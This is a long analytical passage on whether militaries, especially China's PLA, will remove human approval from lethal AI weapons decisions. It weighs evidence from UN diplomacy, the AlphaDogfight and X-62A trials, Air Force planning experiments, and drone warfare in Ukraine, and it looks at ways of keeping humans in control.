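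The Pentagon's latest annual report on China's military, published in December 2025, describes AI as a way for the PLA to improve drones, intelligence analysis and decision support, among other things. Decision-support software advises a commander and can make decisions much faster while leaving them to a person, as it did in Murray's artillery exercises in 2020.

Swarms come closest to what premise 3 describes. At the 2024 Zhuhai air show, a state-owned electronics company presented a swarm system in which one truck launches 48 drones and one command vehicle can control 96. In January 2026, Chinese state television reported that one soldier could supervise more than 200 drones, which use their own algorithms to divide the work and carry on when jamming cuts their links.

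Approving 200 attacks at 3 seconds each would take 10 minutes. The soldier would more likely approve a group of targets before launch, which keeps a human in the loop, or send the swarm to attack whatever matches a description, which doesn't. Both options use the same hardware, and the broadcast did not make clear which one the PLA intends. American programmes are ambiguous in the same way, including the swarm at Fort Campbell that two commanders directed.

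The clearest evidence of machines choosing targets in an attack comes from arms sales. In November 2019 Mark Esper, then US defence secretary, said that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones advertised as capable of full autonomy, including lethal strikes. This shows that Chinese firms want to offer such weapons and that the government lets them advertise this capability. But advertisers exaggerate, and an export drone is only indirect evidence of how the PLA would fight.

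### What China tells the United Nations

China has supported a ban on some autonomous weapons since April 2018, when its delegation in Geneva endorsed a short protocol against the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It soon clarified that it opposed only their use, not their development. In an article that year, Kania called China's position strategic ambiguity and pointed out that the Chinese air force released details of a competition for fully autonomous drone swarms on the same day as the endorsement.

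The definition matters more than the ban. In 2018, and again in a working paper of 2022, China listed five characteristics of the weapons it considers unacceptable. The weapon is lethal. No person intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task. Nobody can stop it once it has started. It kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets. And it learns by itself, expanding its abilities beyond what people expected. The usual reading is that a weapon must have all five. Writing them as *L*, *A*, *N*, *K* and *E*, the condition for a ban is

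*L* and *A* and *N* and *K* and *E*,

so a weapon that lacks any one of them escapes. Applied to four weapons, the test gives these results:

| Weapon | Lethal | No human control throughout | Cannot be stopped | Kills regardless of target | Learns beyond expectations | Banned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ship's gun in automatic mode | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Drone that hunts for tanks, with a working link | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
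| The same drone after jamming cuts its link | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Drone that attacks anything that moves and retrains itself in flight | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Hardly any commander would want the last weapon, because it would attack its own side. The third worries most critics because it chooses its own targets and nobody can call it back. Yet the test doesn't rule it out, because the weapon looks only for tanks and doesn't learn.

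China's 2022 paper also describes acceptable weapons. They may be highly autonomous, but they must stay under human control and people must be able to suspend them at any time. The jammed drone doesn't meet that standard either, so China has neither proposed to ban it nor called it acceptable. A Chinese official who wanted to keep the option of fielding such drones would have little reason to close this gap.

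In other forums, China has supported general principles more readily than detailed ones. It told states in Geneva in December 2021 that weapons must remain under human control. In 2023 it joined a call for responsible military AI at a conference in The Hague, but the following year in Seoul it declined to endorse a more specific document that about 60 countries accepted. It abstained when the General Assembly voted on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024.

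In late 2026 attention turned to whether China would accept a new protocol. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a plan by Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, for states to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons and complete a draft by 2028. The November conference did not adopt the plan, and *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) blames those two countries. Its account of the final days doesn't mention China, so it isn't evidence that Chinese diplomats blocked the protocol or changed their position. China had already endorsed a protocol in 2018, but its support for a ban on drones that attack autonomously when jammed would be new.

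Some people in China do want more active diplomacy. Yang (2026) reports in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* that Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, told an audience at Tsinghua University in summer 2026 that China and the United States should lead the rule-making instead of waiting for Europe. At the same event, Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, said that countries broadly agree that people must keep control over the use of force, but he thought a global convention was unrealistic for now. Countries have found it easy to agree on this principle because almost any weapon fits someone's idea of human control.

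### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC that both leaders wanted people to stay involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of the agreement from Bessent. The first is that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", where "SI" (super intelligence) is the Trump administration's name for AI. The second is that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and the third is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

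The first version would cover every shot, so the US Navy would break it whenever the Phalanx fired in automatic mode, unless switching the gun on counts as human involvement. The other two cover only major operations. An officer who ordered 200 drones to attack a harbour would satisfy both, even if the drones then chose every target. Kendall could sign the third version without contradicting his 2023 remarks, which were about what happens once a fight has begun.

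The Chinese account is even vaguer. According to *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The report does not mention military decisions. Xi may have said more in private, or Bessent may have applied a general remark to the military. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

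The agreement still has some value. In 2024 Xi accepted human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and by Bessent's account the agreement extends this to major conventional attacks. It is also easier for the two governments to ask each other what they mean, because they agreed in September to create a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The meeting also doesn't fit the view that the United States is held back by scruples that China lacks. In Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warns that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi asks for human control.

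How far should such statements change anyone's estimate of what the PLA will do? That depends on whether a government with other plans would have said the same. In terms of odds,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the statement if China plans to remove people) / (chance of the statement if it doesn't).

Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that China plans to remove human judgment should lower that estimate only slightly when China promises human control, because a government with such a plan would still have good reasons to make the promise. If the chance of it doing so is 90%, against 95% for a government without such a plan, the estimate falls to just under 49%. These numbers are invented, but any plausible ones give a small change. A promise that risked exposing such a plan, such as one to let foreign inspectors examine a swarm's control software, would lower the estimate much further,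 because a government with the plan would be far less likely to make it.

### Each side reads the other

"Mirror-imaging" is intelligence analysts' term for the mistake of assuming that an opponent thinks as they do. In the debate about autonomous weapons, both the Chinese and the Americans make it. Kania found that careful analysis of American military initiatives influenced the PLA's early thinking about AI, and that the PLA feared a "generational gap" between its abilities and those of the United States. Americans then read the Chinese writings and cite them as proof of what China will do.

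As deputy defence secretary, Work promoted the plan to regain a technological lead through AI and robots, which Chinese analysts later studied. He then helped to lead the Commission, whose final report, as Pollpeter and Kerrigan quote it, warned that China might "not be constrained by the same rigorous testing and ethical code" as the US military. If a Chinese essay took its sense of urgency from a speech in Washington, citing that essay in Washington as a warning adds little to what the speaker already believed.

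Some Chinese writing also exaggerates American capabilities. One Chinese author in the CNA survey claimed, citing unnamed media reports, that the US military had used a brain-control weapon in 2007 to make many Iraqi insurgents surrender. Another listed experimental vehicles, including the HTV-2, as a way for the United States to seize the strategic initiative, but the United States never fielded the HTV-2. PLA readers who accept either account will overestimate what they have to match. American readers should be careful not to make the same mistake with Chinese claims about command by machines.

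A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose each side would automate its forces by an amount *a* for reasons of its own, such as jamming, and adds a fraction *b* of whatever it expects from the other. If both forecast correctly, each ends up at

*a* / (1 − *b*).

Each side automates twice as much as it would alone if *b* is one half, and ten times as much if *b* is nine tenths. In the second case, nearly all of the automation is a response to the other side's. Each side could then cite the other's weapons as proof that premise 3 had been right from the start.

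Mirror-imaging doesn't make the premise false. Both militaries face jamming and time pressure, so American and Chinese officers could reach the same conclusion independently. Chen's essay shows that one Chinese officer had reached it before the term "hyperwar" was coined. But a quotation from a Chinese journal is much better evidence when its author argues from PLA exercises than from American plans.

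### What can be said about intent

The PLA wants weapons that can complete an attack without a pilot, and many of its writers would let those weapons make tactical choices. A limited version of premise 3, in which Chinese drones sometimes select their own targets, is therefore likely enough that American planners should prepare for it. There is very little public evidence that the PLA intends to let machines decide when to start an attack, and the Party has strong reasons to prevent it. Since the United States is developing similar drones under a directive that permits them, the limited version doesn't yet give China the advantage that step 4 requires.

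The premise would be much stronger if a leaked manual showed that the PLA lets a swarm keep searching for new targets after it has destroyed the approved ones. It would also be stronger if the PLA issued a tender for drones without any means of recall, or rewarded commanders in an exercise for leaving target selection to software when they had the time and the connection to do it themselves. Combat use would be the strongest evidence. The premise would be weaker if the PLA published an equivalent of Directive 3000.09 with stricter terms, if it required in its tenders that drones return or switch off when they lose contact, or if Chinese diplomats proposed a ban covering the jammed drone in the table.

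The PLA may also be undecided. As with the Phalanx, a change of orders can alter how much human control a swarm operates under, and officers who insist on approving targets in peacetime may stop insisting after they lose their first ship. The design of the control software is therefore better evidence of the PLA's intentions than what its officers write. If the software lets a unit commander turn off target approval, the PLA can postpone the decision until a war starts. If only the Central Military Commission can turn it off, Beijing has already decided not to leave that choice to unit commanders.

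## What have tests and wars shown about letting machines decide?

Premise 2 of the argument is that the delay caused by human approval decides who wins. A fair test would set two forces with the same weapons, sensors and software against each other, and make only one of them wait for a person's approval before each shot. Nobody has published the results of such a test. The best-known trials compare a machine with a person doing the same job, and the two sides in a war differ in many other ways. So we have to estimate how much waiting for approval hurts a force from evidence gathered for other purposes.

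### Five dogfights in a simulator

In August 2020 DARPA held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which AI programs from eight companies flew simulated F-16s against each other. The winner, a program called Falco from the small company Heron Systems, then fought an Air Force pilot with the call sign "Banger", who had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had graduated from the Air Force's weapons school. Falco won 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) reports that the program that came second also beat a graduate of the school's F-16 course 5–0.

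Falco had an advantage that no pilot has in combat, because the simulator gave it the exact position and motion of both aircraft at every moment. Banger had to look for the opponent through a virtual-reality headset. The scoring also rewarded precision. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, an aircraft did damage by holding its opponent inside a cone one degree wide and 3,000 feet long, rather than by firing a gun. The cone was only about 52 feet across at its widest.

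Some simplifications also favoured the human pilot. Banger sat in a chair, felt none of the g-forces of a real turning fight, and could change tactics between rounds, whereas the rules barred Falco from learning during the event. Both aircraft routinely broke the training rule against passing within 500 feet of each other. Banger thought the habit of obeying that rule made pilots reluctant to take some of the shots Falco took, and that reluctance would probably give AI a real advantage in war.

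Five fights are also a small sample. If Falco had only a 55% chance of winning each one, it would still win all five about one time in twenty. Justin Mock, who commentated for DARPA, praised Falco's "superhuman aiming ability" but did not consider the trials definitive. Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) quotes him as saying that "in this specific scenario, we've got AI that works."

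The result is good evidence that a machine can out-fly and out-aim a person at close range. It doesn't show how a machine would perform if a person had to approve its attacks, because Banger was flying an aircraft, not approving Falco's shots. A person could authorize Falco to attack one particular aircraft before the dogfight starts. That would keep a human in the loop, and Falco would still have every advantage it had over Banger.

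### The X-62A and the missing score

DARPA next moved the software into a real aircraft, the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that AI can fly it. The X-62A made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and in the final month it fought mock dogfights with a crewed F-16 over California. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports that two pilots stayed aboard the X-62A for safety. They never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, although the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at a combined 1,200 miles an hour.

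Officials withheld the score for "national security reasons". They would have a motive to hide either a win or a loss, so their silence is not evidence of either. The closest thing to a result came from the Associated Press, whose reporter watched Kendall's flight in the X-62A in May 2024. *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* (Copp, 2024) reported that some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots in air-to-air combat, but gave no number of fights and no rules of engagement.

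Even a published score would not show how well the AI fights when it has to find its opponent with its own sensors. The crewed F-16 carried a pod that transmitted its position to the X-62A, according to The War Zone's *Next Big Challenge For AI Dogfighting Is Keeping Track Of Enemies*. The programme's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, pointed out that these data were noisier than a simulator's. But an enemy will not transmit its position. Search (2025), an Air Force test pilot, adds in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that the AI received fewer than 100 numbers describing its opponent, whereas real sensors might produce megabits of data every second that software must interpret. Search writes that the aircraft had not yet been tested with real sensors, against an uncooperative opponent, in a contested environment, or on any mission other than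 air-to-air combat.

Chinese military researchers also report that a small drone flown by AI beat one that a person controlled from the ground, according to Flying's *AI-Powered Pilot Dominates Human Rival in Aerial Dogfight*. A pilot on the ground has a poorer view than one in a cockpit, so part of the AI's advantage may have come from the human flying remotely.

### Battle plans in under a minute

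The argument covers whole battles as well as dogfights that last minutes. In a battle, staffs must decide which aircraft will attack what, from where and with which support. The Air Force has tested AI on this work in a series of experiments called DASH, held in Las Vegas. Companies get about two weeks to build a planning tool, and military staff then solve invented problems with and without it. The output is a set of "courses of action", or outline plans that a commander can choose between.

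| Experiment | People without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-2, summer 2025 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans valid | Under a minute; 97% valid for the best tool |
| Follow-up, May 2026 | One tasking in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six in the same time, by one officer's account |

Breaking Defense reported that the first experiment had already made decisions seven times as fast and produced three times as many "valid" solutions. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account by Henley, is the source of the DASH-3 figures and describes the tools as "up to 90% faster" than traditional methods. Cutting 19 minutes by 90% leaves nearly two minutes, not under one, so the two figures probably measure different things, perhaps the whole task and the computer's part of it.

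Henley's account uses the phrase "viable and tactically valid" without defining "valid" or specifying who judged the plans, by what standard, or how many there were. The clearest hint comes from the previous experiment, in which some of the AI's plans were flawed. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives Major General Robert Claude's example of a plan that chose an infrared-guided weapon for a cloudy day. A valid plan is probably one that the available aircraft and weapons could carry out. That standard is useful, but a plan can meet it and still lose to an enemy who expected it.

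The comparison between 97% and 48% also favors the machines because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. The Air Force has not published the score of the best human team or the worst tool. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the experiments, gave other caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers deliberately took the staff outside their training and put them under stress. Everyone worked with unclassified stand-ins for the real data. The company behind the best tool had also cleaned up all the briefing material beforehand so that its software could read it.

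Ohlund also noted that drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can execute. If every step took 19 minutes, the process would take just over four hours, and cutting one step to two minutes would save 7% of that time. The Air Force is working on this, and the experiment in May 2026 linked tools for three functions. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that early trends matched the previous results, though analysis was still under way.

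If the AI takes two minutes and an officer then spends one minute choosing the plan, the Air Force staff's time falls from 19 minutes to three. Removing the officer as well would save one more minute.

That changes if the officer has to read every solution. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that two companies' tools in DASH-2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At ten seconds per solution, an officer would need about 50 minutes for each problem. The software would have to narrow the options first, and its ranking would shape the decision. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that Claude concluded a person would have to stay in the loop "for the foreseeable future" because the errors were subtle.

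Software that greatly reduces the time needed to draft plans has also been within reach for a long time. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016), which cites related studies from 2002, describes an experiment with a program called CADET. Nine US officers graded plans for five brigade attacks. The program's plans were reformatted to look like the human ones, so it was hard for the officers to tell whose plan they were grading. In that respect the experiment was better designed than DASH. The grades were essentially the same, but CADET took about 20 minutes and the human staffs about 16 person-hours. CADET's designers still expected a person to work with it. Armies that kept planning by hand did not obviously lose wars for lack of such software.

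### What automatic guidance did in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine offers the largest measured gain from autonomy. In CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, drones that steer themselves to the target hit it about 70 to 80% of the time, compared with 10 to 20% for drones that a pilot flies all the way. If each drone hits with probability *p*, a unit needs on average

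1 / *p*

drones per hit. That is between five and ten by hand and fewer than two with automatic guidance, which roughly agrees with CSIS's separate estimate that units now need one or two drones per target rather than eight or nine.

The figures come from a study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, not from a controlled trial. Manufacturers have a reason to quote their best results. Crews may also have used the new drones on easier targets, and Ukrainian forces counted a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target as a success. CSIS describes the improvement as three to four times, although its percentages imply a range of 3.5 to eight times. Even a threefold improvement would be very large.

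In these attacks, a human pilot picked out a vehicle on the screen and locked the software onto it, and the drone then followed the vehicle by itself. CSIS found that decisions to engage remained "squarely in the human domain". So the best-documented benefit of autonomy in this war came from drones with a human in the loop.

Ukraine adopted this guidance mainly to counter jamming rather than slow reactions. A small attack drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 36 seconds to cover the last kilometre, which gives a pilot with a working link ample time to react. CSIS also names pilots' lack of skill as a cause of misses. Automatic guidance has cut training for new operators to between half an hour and a day, which matters a great deal to an army short of soldiers.

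Ukraine adopted AI guidance slowly at first. It began buying 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Breaking Defense reported an estimate that the military wanted AI guidance in at least half of its 2025 drone purchases. By August 2026 the defence ministry aimed to put machine vision or AI on every drone at the front, according to the Ukrainian news site ForUA, and the state's online marketplace for military units listed 46 such products.

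Remotely controlled machines can also win a fight without choosing targets themselves. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian forces successfully attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. CSIS points out that people were operating all the robots from a distance, so soldiers still made the decisions even though they weren't on the battlefield.

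### Interceptors, and weapons that choose for themselves

Ukraine also sends small drones to ram the long-range attack drones that Russia launches at its cities. These defensive intercepts are slow. Russia's propeller-driven Shahed flies at roughly 185 kilometres an hour, so an interceptor flying at 300 kilometres an hour needs more than two and a half minutes to close a five-kilometre gap from behind. That gives the operator time to choose a target and even to change it.

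The last second is harder because, if the two meet head-on, they close at about 135 metres per second. With a video delay of a fifth of a second, the Shahed is 27 metres nearer than it appears on the operator's screen. Software on board the interceptor avoids that delay. Machine speed clearly helps with this steering, which happens after a person has chosen the target. Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* says that both sides are rapidly deploying interceptors with autonomous AI, but it gives no hit rates. Jet-powered attack drones and large raids both leave less time for each target.

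Evidence of weapons that choose their own targets is thinner, though growing. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, that could attack without a data link, but it did not establish that the drone had killed anyone in that mode. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence said a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. Investigators can identify a drone's computer and software from its wreckage, but they have a harder time telling whether a person approved the final target.

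Ukrainian units now make similar claims about their own weapons. Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe, ran a headline with a quotation that translates as "Found it, hit it. Already without an operator." The same report quotes a user who says that the AI can detect a target a kilometre away that the person can't see, and draws a box around it. The person can still approve the target, but if only the machine can detect it, they are relying on the machine's identification.

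Analysts are more cautious. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* described both sides in mid-2025 as adding limited functions to their drones on the way to fully AI-run ones. More than a year later, McAuliffe (2026) judged in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but thought it plausible that hundreds or thousands of them would be on it within a few years. UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), a Ukrainian report from the same month, also concluded that the technology can't yet fully replace the operator.

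Ukraine's medium-range drones, which fly between 30 and 200 kilometres and attack supply convoys, are better evidence for the argument. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, credits them with beginning to shift the initiative in Ukraine's favour since late 2025. They home in on their targets semi-autonomously, partly because distance can break the radio link to an operator. By the radio horizon formula, an antenna 10 metres up loses contact with a drone flying at 100 metres after about 54 kilometres, unless a relay or satellite carries the signal.

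If a drone loses its link before anyone has found a convoy, a rule requiring human approval prevents it from attacking. Suppose this happens to six drones in ten. The side that requires approval then gets four possible attacks from ten launches, while a side that lets its drones choose targets gets ten, minus those wasted on decoys, tractors and friendly vehicles. A difference that large could decide a campaign. This is a stronger argument for removing approval than the dogfights are, but it depends on the link failing rather than on how long a person takes to decide, so a better relay would weaken it.

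### A thousand targets in a day

The 2026 war with Iran is the clearest example of how fast a force can attack while people still approve the targets. US Central Command said its forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, who had described the Red Sea captains' 9 to 15 seconds two years earlier, said in March that AI tools had cut work that used to take hours or days to seconds. He also said that people would always make the final decision about what to shoot.

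One of these tools was the Maven Smart System, software from the company Palantir. Horowitz described such tools to Schneider as dashboards that combine classified and open information about an enemy's forces and make increasingly specific recommendations to commanders. The Lowy Institute article, a short commentary, claims that Maven speeds up targeting decisions tenfold "without sacrificing analytical judgement", but it gives no data on either speed or judgement.

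A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but if twenty officers split them around the clock, each officer would have almost half an hour per target. Planners had probably also prepared many of the targets before the war began. We don't know how long anyone spent on each target, so the pace shows only that a military can carry out a very large number of strikes with human approval.

It also doesn't show that the approvals were good. On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab, and Iranian officials reported more than 150 deaths, most of them children. The *New York Times* later reported that a preliminary US inquiry attributed the strike to outdated target data. If that is right, a current photograph and someone with time to look at it would have helped, but a faster decision would not have. *AI military targeting may move faster than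 humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics raised this concern more generally at a hearing in Washington that September.

### What usually runs out first

Approval is one stage in a process, and the slowest stage sets the pace. Let *F* be the number of targets a force can find in a day, *A* the number its officers can approve and *W* the number for which it has weapons within range. The number it can strike is

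min(*F*, *A*, *W*).

If officers can approve 1,000 targets and the force has weapons for 300, removing the officers adds nothing.

The supply of weapons often limits how much a force can fire. Ukrainian troops withdrew from the town of Avdiivka in February 2024 after months in which Russian guns fired several times as many shells as theirs. During the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, US forces fired more than 100 interceptors from THAAD, an American ballistic missile defense system. That was about a quarter of the US stock, according to press estimates. A computer authorized to fire by itself would have used up the interceptors at least as fast.

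At other times nobody can find the target. In the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft patrolled western Iraq for mobile Scud missile launchers. According to a later RAND Corporation study, controllers sent them to launch sites 42 times, and the crews found a target well enough to drop weapons eight times. The pilots had authority to attack, but their sensors could not pick out a truck in the desert at night.

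Supplies and politics also limit how quickly a force can get results. The Russian column that stalled north of Kyiv in 2022 was short of fuel and stuck on a few roads. In the spring of 2025 the United States struck more than 1,000 Houthi targets in about seven weeks, then accepted a truce that covered American ships while the Houthis went on firing at Israel. Hitting the same targets sooner would not have settled what the United States wanted from the Houthis or what it would give in return.

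Supporters of the argument can also find their best answer to all this in the formula. If cheap drones raise *W* and AI raises *F*, then *A* becomes the smallest number, and approval will limit a force even though it never did before. Ukraine has avoided this because it has thousands of pilots, each of whom approves a few attacks. One soldier with 200 drones would reach the limit quickly, unless a single approval covered a group. Past wars are therefore a poor guide to a war between large swarms, and supporters can reasonably say that their argument is about the next war.

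### Better predictions and human judgment

*Prediction and Judgment*, a 2022 paper in *International Security* by the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay, gives a deeper reason to doubt that better AI makes people dispensable. They treat AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction, which means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in an image is a missile launcher. Judgment means deciding which outcomes are worth having and how bad each mistake would be. When the price of one of two things that people use together falls, demand for the other usually rises, so less expensive prediction should make judgment more valuable.

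A decision to fire shows how the two fit together. Suppose a computer gives the probability *p* that a truck is a missile launcher. Destroying a real launcher brings a benefit *B*, and hitting the wrong truck does harm *C*. Firing pays on average if

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

On an empty road, where *B* and *C* might be about equal, the threshold is 50%. Next to a hospital, *C* might be 99 times *B*, which raises the threshold to 99%. At 95% certainty, a computer should fire in the first case but not in the second. More images of trucks can change *p*, but they can't determine *C*, so somebody has to choose its value. A force that finds ten times as many trucks has ten times as many of these choices to make.

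Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machines to take over tasks where the data are good and people agree on the aim. These conditions are more common in supply and administration than in command. They also expect enemies to respond by corrupting data and creating situations unfamiliar to the machines, so wars may become longer and more confused.

The usual reply is that judgment is useless if it comes too late. Even an officer who weighs *B* and *C* perfectly can't help if that takes 20 seconds and the missile leaves only 8 seconds to respond. This is correct, but it is compatible with their theory. When a missile is heading for a ship, *C* is small, *B* is the ship, and both are the same every time, so officers can make the judgment once, in advance. The same is true of a dogfight in which someone has already identified the opponent as hostile.

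The theory is harder to apply to close combat on the ground. A soldier or robot entering a building may have half a second to decide whether the figure behind a door is armed, and there may be a family behind the next door. There is no time for a second person to approve the decision, and the situations vary too much for anyone to settle it in advance. An army will lose soldiers if it waits for approval at each door, but letting a machine decide means trusting it with judgment as well as prediction.

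Advances in AI since 2022 also let machines do some of what Goldfarb and Lindsay counted as judgment. The DASH tools weighed risk, fuel and time against each other, and current models can generate arguments about whether an attack would cause excessive harm to civilians. A commander still has to decide whose values the machine should apply, but could do so weeks before the battle.

### Has anyone lost a battle while waiting for approval?

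No force is publicly known to have lost a battle because a person had to approve a shot. The closest cases are smaller or have other causes.

On the first night of the war in Afghanistan, in October 2001, an American Predator drone followed a convoy thought to carry Mullah Omar, the leader of the Taliban. Commanders debated whether to fire, and he escaped. Accounts differ over who held up the strike, but slow approval does seem to have lost the United States a valuable target. The delay came from a discussion between headquarters about a building and the people in it, which took minutes or longer. The Taliban still lost Kabul within weeks.

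The attack on the frigate USS *Stark* more closely matches the example that the argument's supporters favour. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the ship with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The crew had been tracking the jet but did not recognize the attack in time, and nobody had put the ship's Phalanx gun in automatic mode. Automatic mode might have protected the ship, so the case supports switching on automatic defences early. But the crew were not waiting for permission to fire, and the Navy blamed the officers for failing to use the defences they had.

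The lack of a known defeat caused by waiting for human approval is limited evidence, because no two forces with large autonomous swarms have fought each other, and a navy that lost a ship this way might keep the reason secret. The Pentagon could learn more by flying the X-62A against the same pilots twice, once with a person approving each simulated shot and once without. It could also run a swarm exercise in which one team needs approval for every target, another for each group of targets and a third for none. If the first team lost and the second did as well as the third, the results would favour having people approve targets in groups over removing people altogether.

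## Can people stay in control without approving every shot?

People can decide what a weapon may target long before it fires. A decision made an hour or a month in advance adds nothing to *h*, the approval time in the ship example, because nobody has to make it while the missile is on its way. US policy, in Directive 3000.09, already accepts judgment that people exercise in advance. If this kind of control is good enough, Kendall's warning applies only to forces that require approval for each shot.

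### Deciding before the fight

Approving a group takes one decision instead of many. Suppose eight tracks leave the same stretch of coast within a minute, all flying low at the same speed. The ship's officer approves all eight, and the computer shares out the interceptors. The danger is that one of them is friendly. If each track has an independent chance *q* of being friendly, the chance that a group of *k* contains at least one friend is

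1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

With *q* at 1%, that chance is about 8% for eight tracks and 63% for a hundred. Assuming independence is pessimistic, since drones that launch together are usually all hostile. But an officer should group tracks by something they share, such as a launch point, not just because they are on screen together.

A commander can also limit where, when and at what a weapon may fire. An attack drone might be allowed to hit only air-defence radars, inside a box 20 kilometres by 10, for the next forty minutes. If the box holds five civilian vehicles per square kilometre and the software mistakes one in a thousand for a radar, a drone that inspects them all will make one mistake on average. Shrinking the box to 20 square kilometres cuts the average to 0.1, with no change to the software. The time limit matters because information goes out of date. A convoy moving at 40 kilometres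 an hour could be anywhere within 7 kilometres of its last known position after ten minutes, and anywhere within 40 kilometres after an hour, an area 36 times as large.

Limiting the area of operation also keeps software in places its developers prepared it for. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) gives the example of Maven, whose image recognition was first trained on footage of the war in Afghanistan. It was of little use over Ukraine in 2022 until its developers added satellite images of Ukraine to the training data.

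Firing rules are more detailed. A ship's officers might let the computer fire at anything below 30 metres that approaches faster than 250 metres per second and doesn't answer an identification signal. Staff can check such a rule without time pressure, which they can't do with an officer's snap judgment. For example, they can run it against a month of recorded air traffic and count the friendly and civilian aircraft it would have shot at. But a rule fits only the situations its writers imagined, and this one would let the computer fire at a friendly jet returning low and fast with a broken transponder.

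Finally, a person can keep the power to stop the weapon. This causes no delay unless the person steps in, but stepping in more often cuts a mistake short than prevents it. If a battery engages a new target every 30 seconds and its supervisor needs a minute to realize that the targets are friendly, the battery will already have fired two or three times.

A real supervisor may need much longer. When the *Gettysburg* fired on two American jets in December 2024, both missiles left the ship between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m., according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. A legal officer in the carrier group noticed the blue symbols of a friendly aircraft on a track that others had treated as a cruise missile, and a voice on the radio called "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that investigators found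 the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. An immediate order would have come too late for the first jet. It could have protected a third, which the cruiser was tracking as a possible threat but did not fire at. People made the decision to fire in this case, but the same delay would be far more dangerous with a machine that kept firing.

### A ship at sea and a drone far from home

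These methods work much better for the ship than for an attack drone deep in enemy territory.

| Method | Ship under missile attack | Attack drone 500 km inside enemy territory |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a group | Works if the missiles appear together; fails if a friendly jet is among them | Works for targets somebody has already found; fails if they scatter |
| Limits on area, time and target | Works well over open sea; less well under an airline route | Works if the box is small and the information fresh; fails if civilians move in |
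| Firing rules | Work well, because few other objects fly like a missile | Work for a radar that is transmitting; much weaker for trucks |
| Power to stop | Can prevent the next shot, rarely the current one | Fails when the link does |

The ship's crew can combine all of these controls by checking the firing rules in port, switching on automatic fire only when an attack seems likely, and switching it off when their own aircraft return.

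People have little control over the drone after launch. At 185 kilometres an hour, it needs two hours and 42 minutes to fly 500 kilometres. If the two governments agree a ceasefire during the first hour, a drone that has lost its link will still attack. A cruise missile creates the same problem for about half an hour, and it usually flies to a place that somebody picked.

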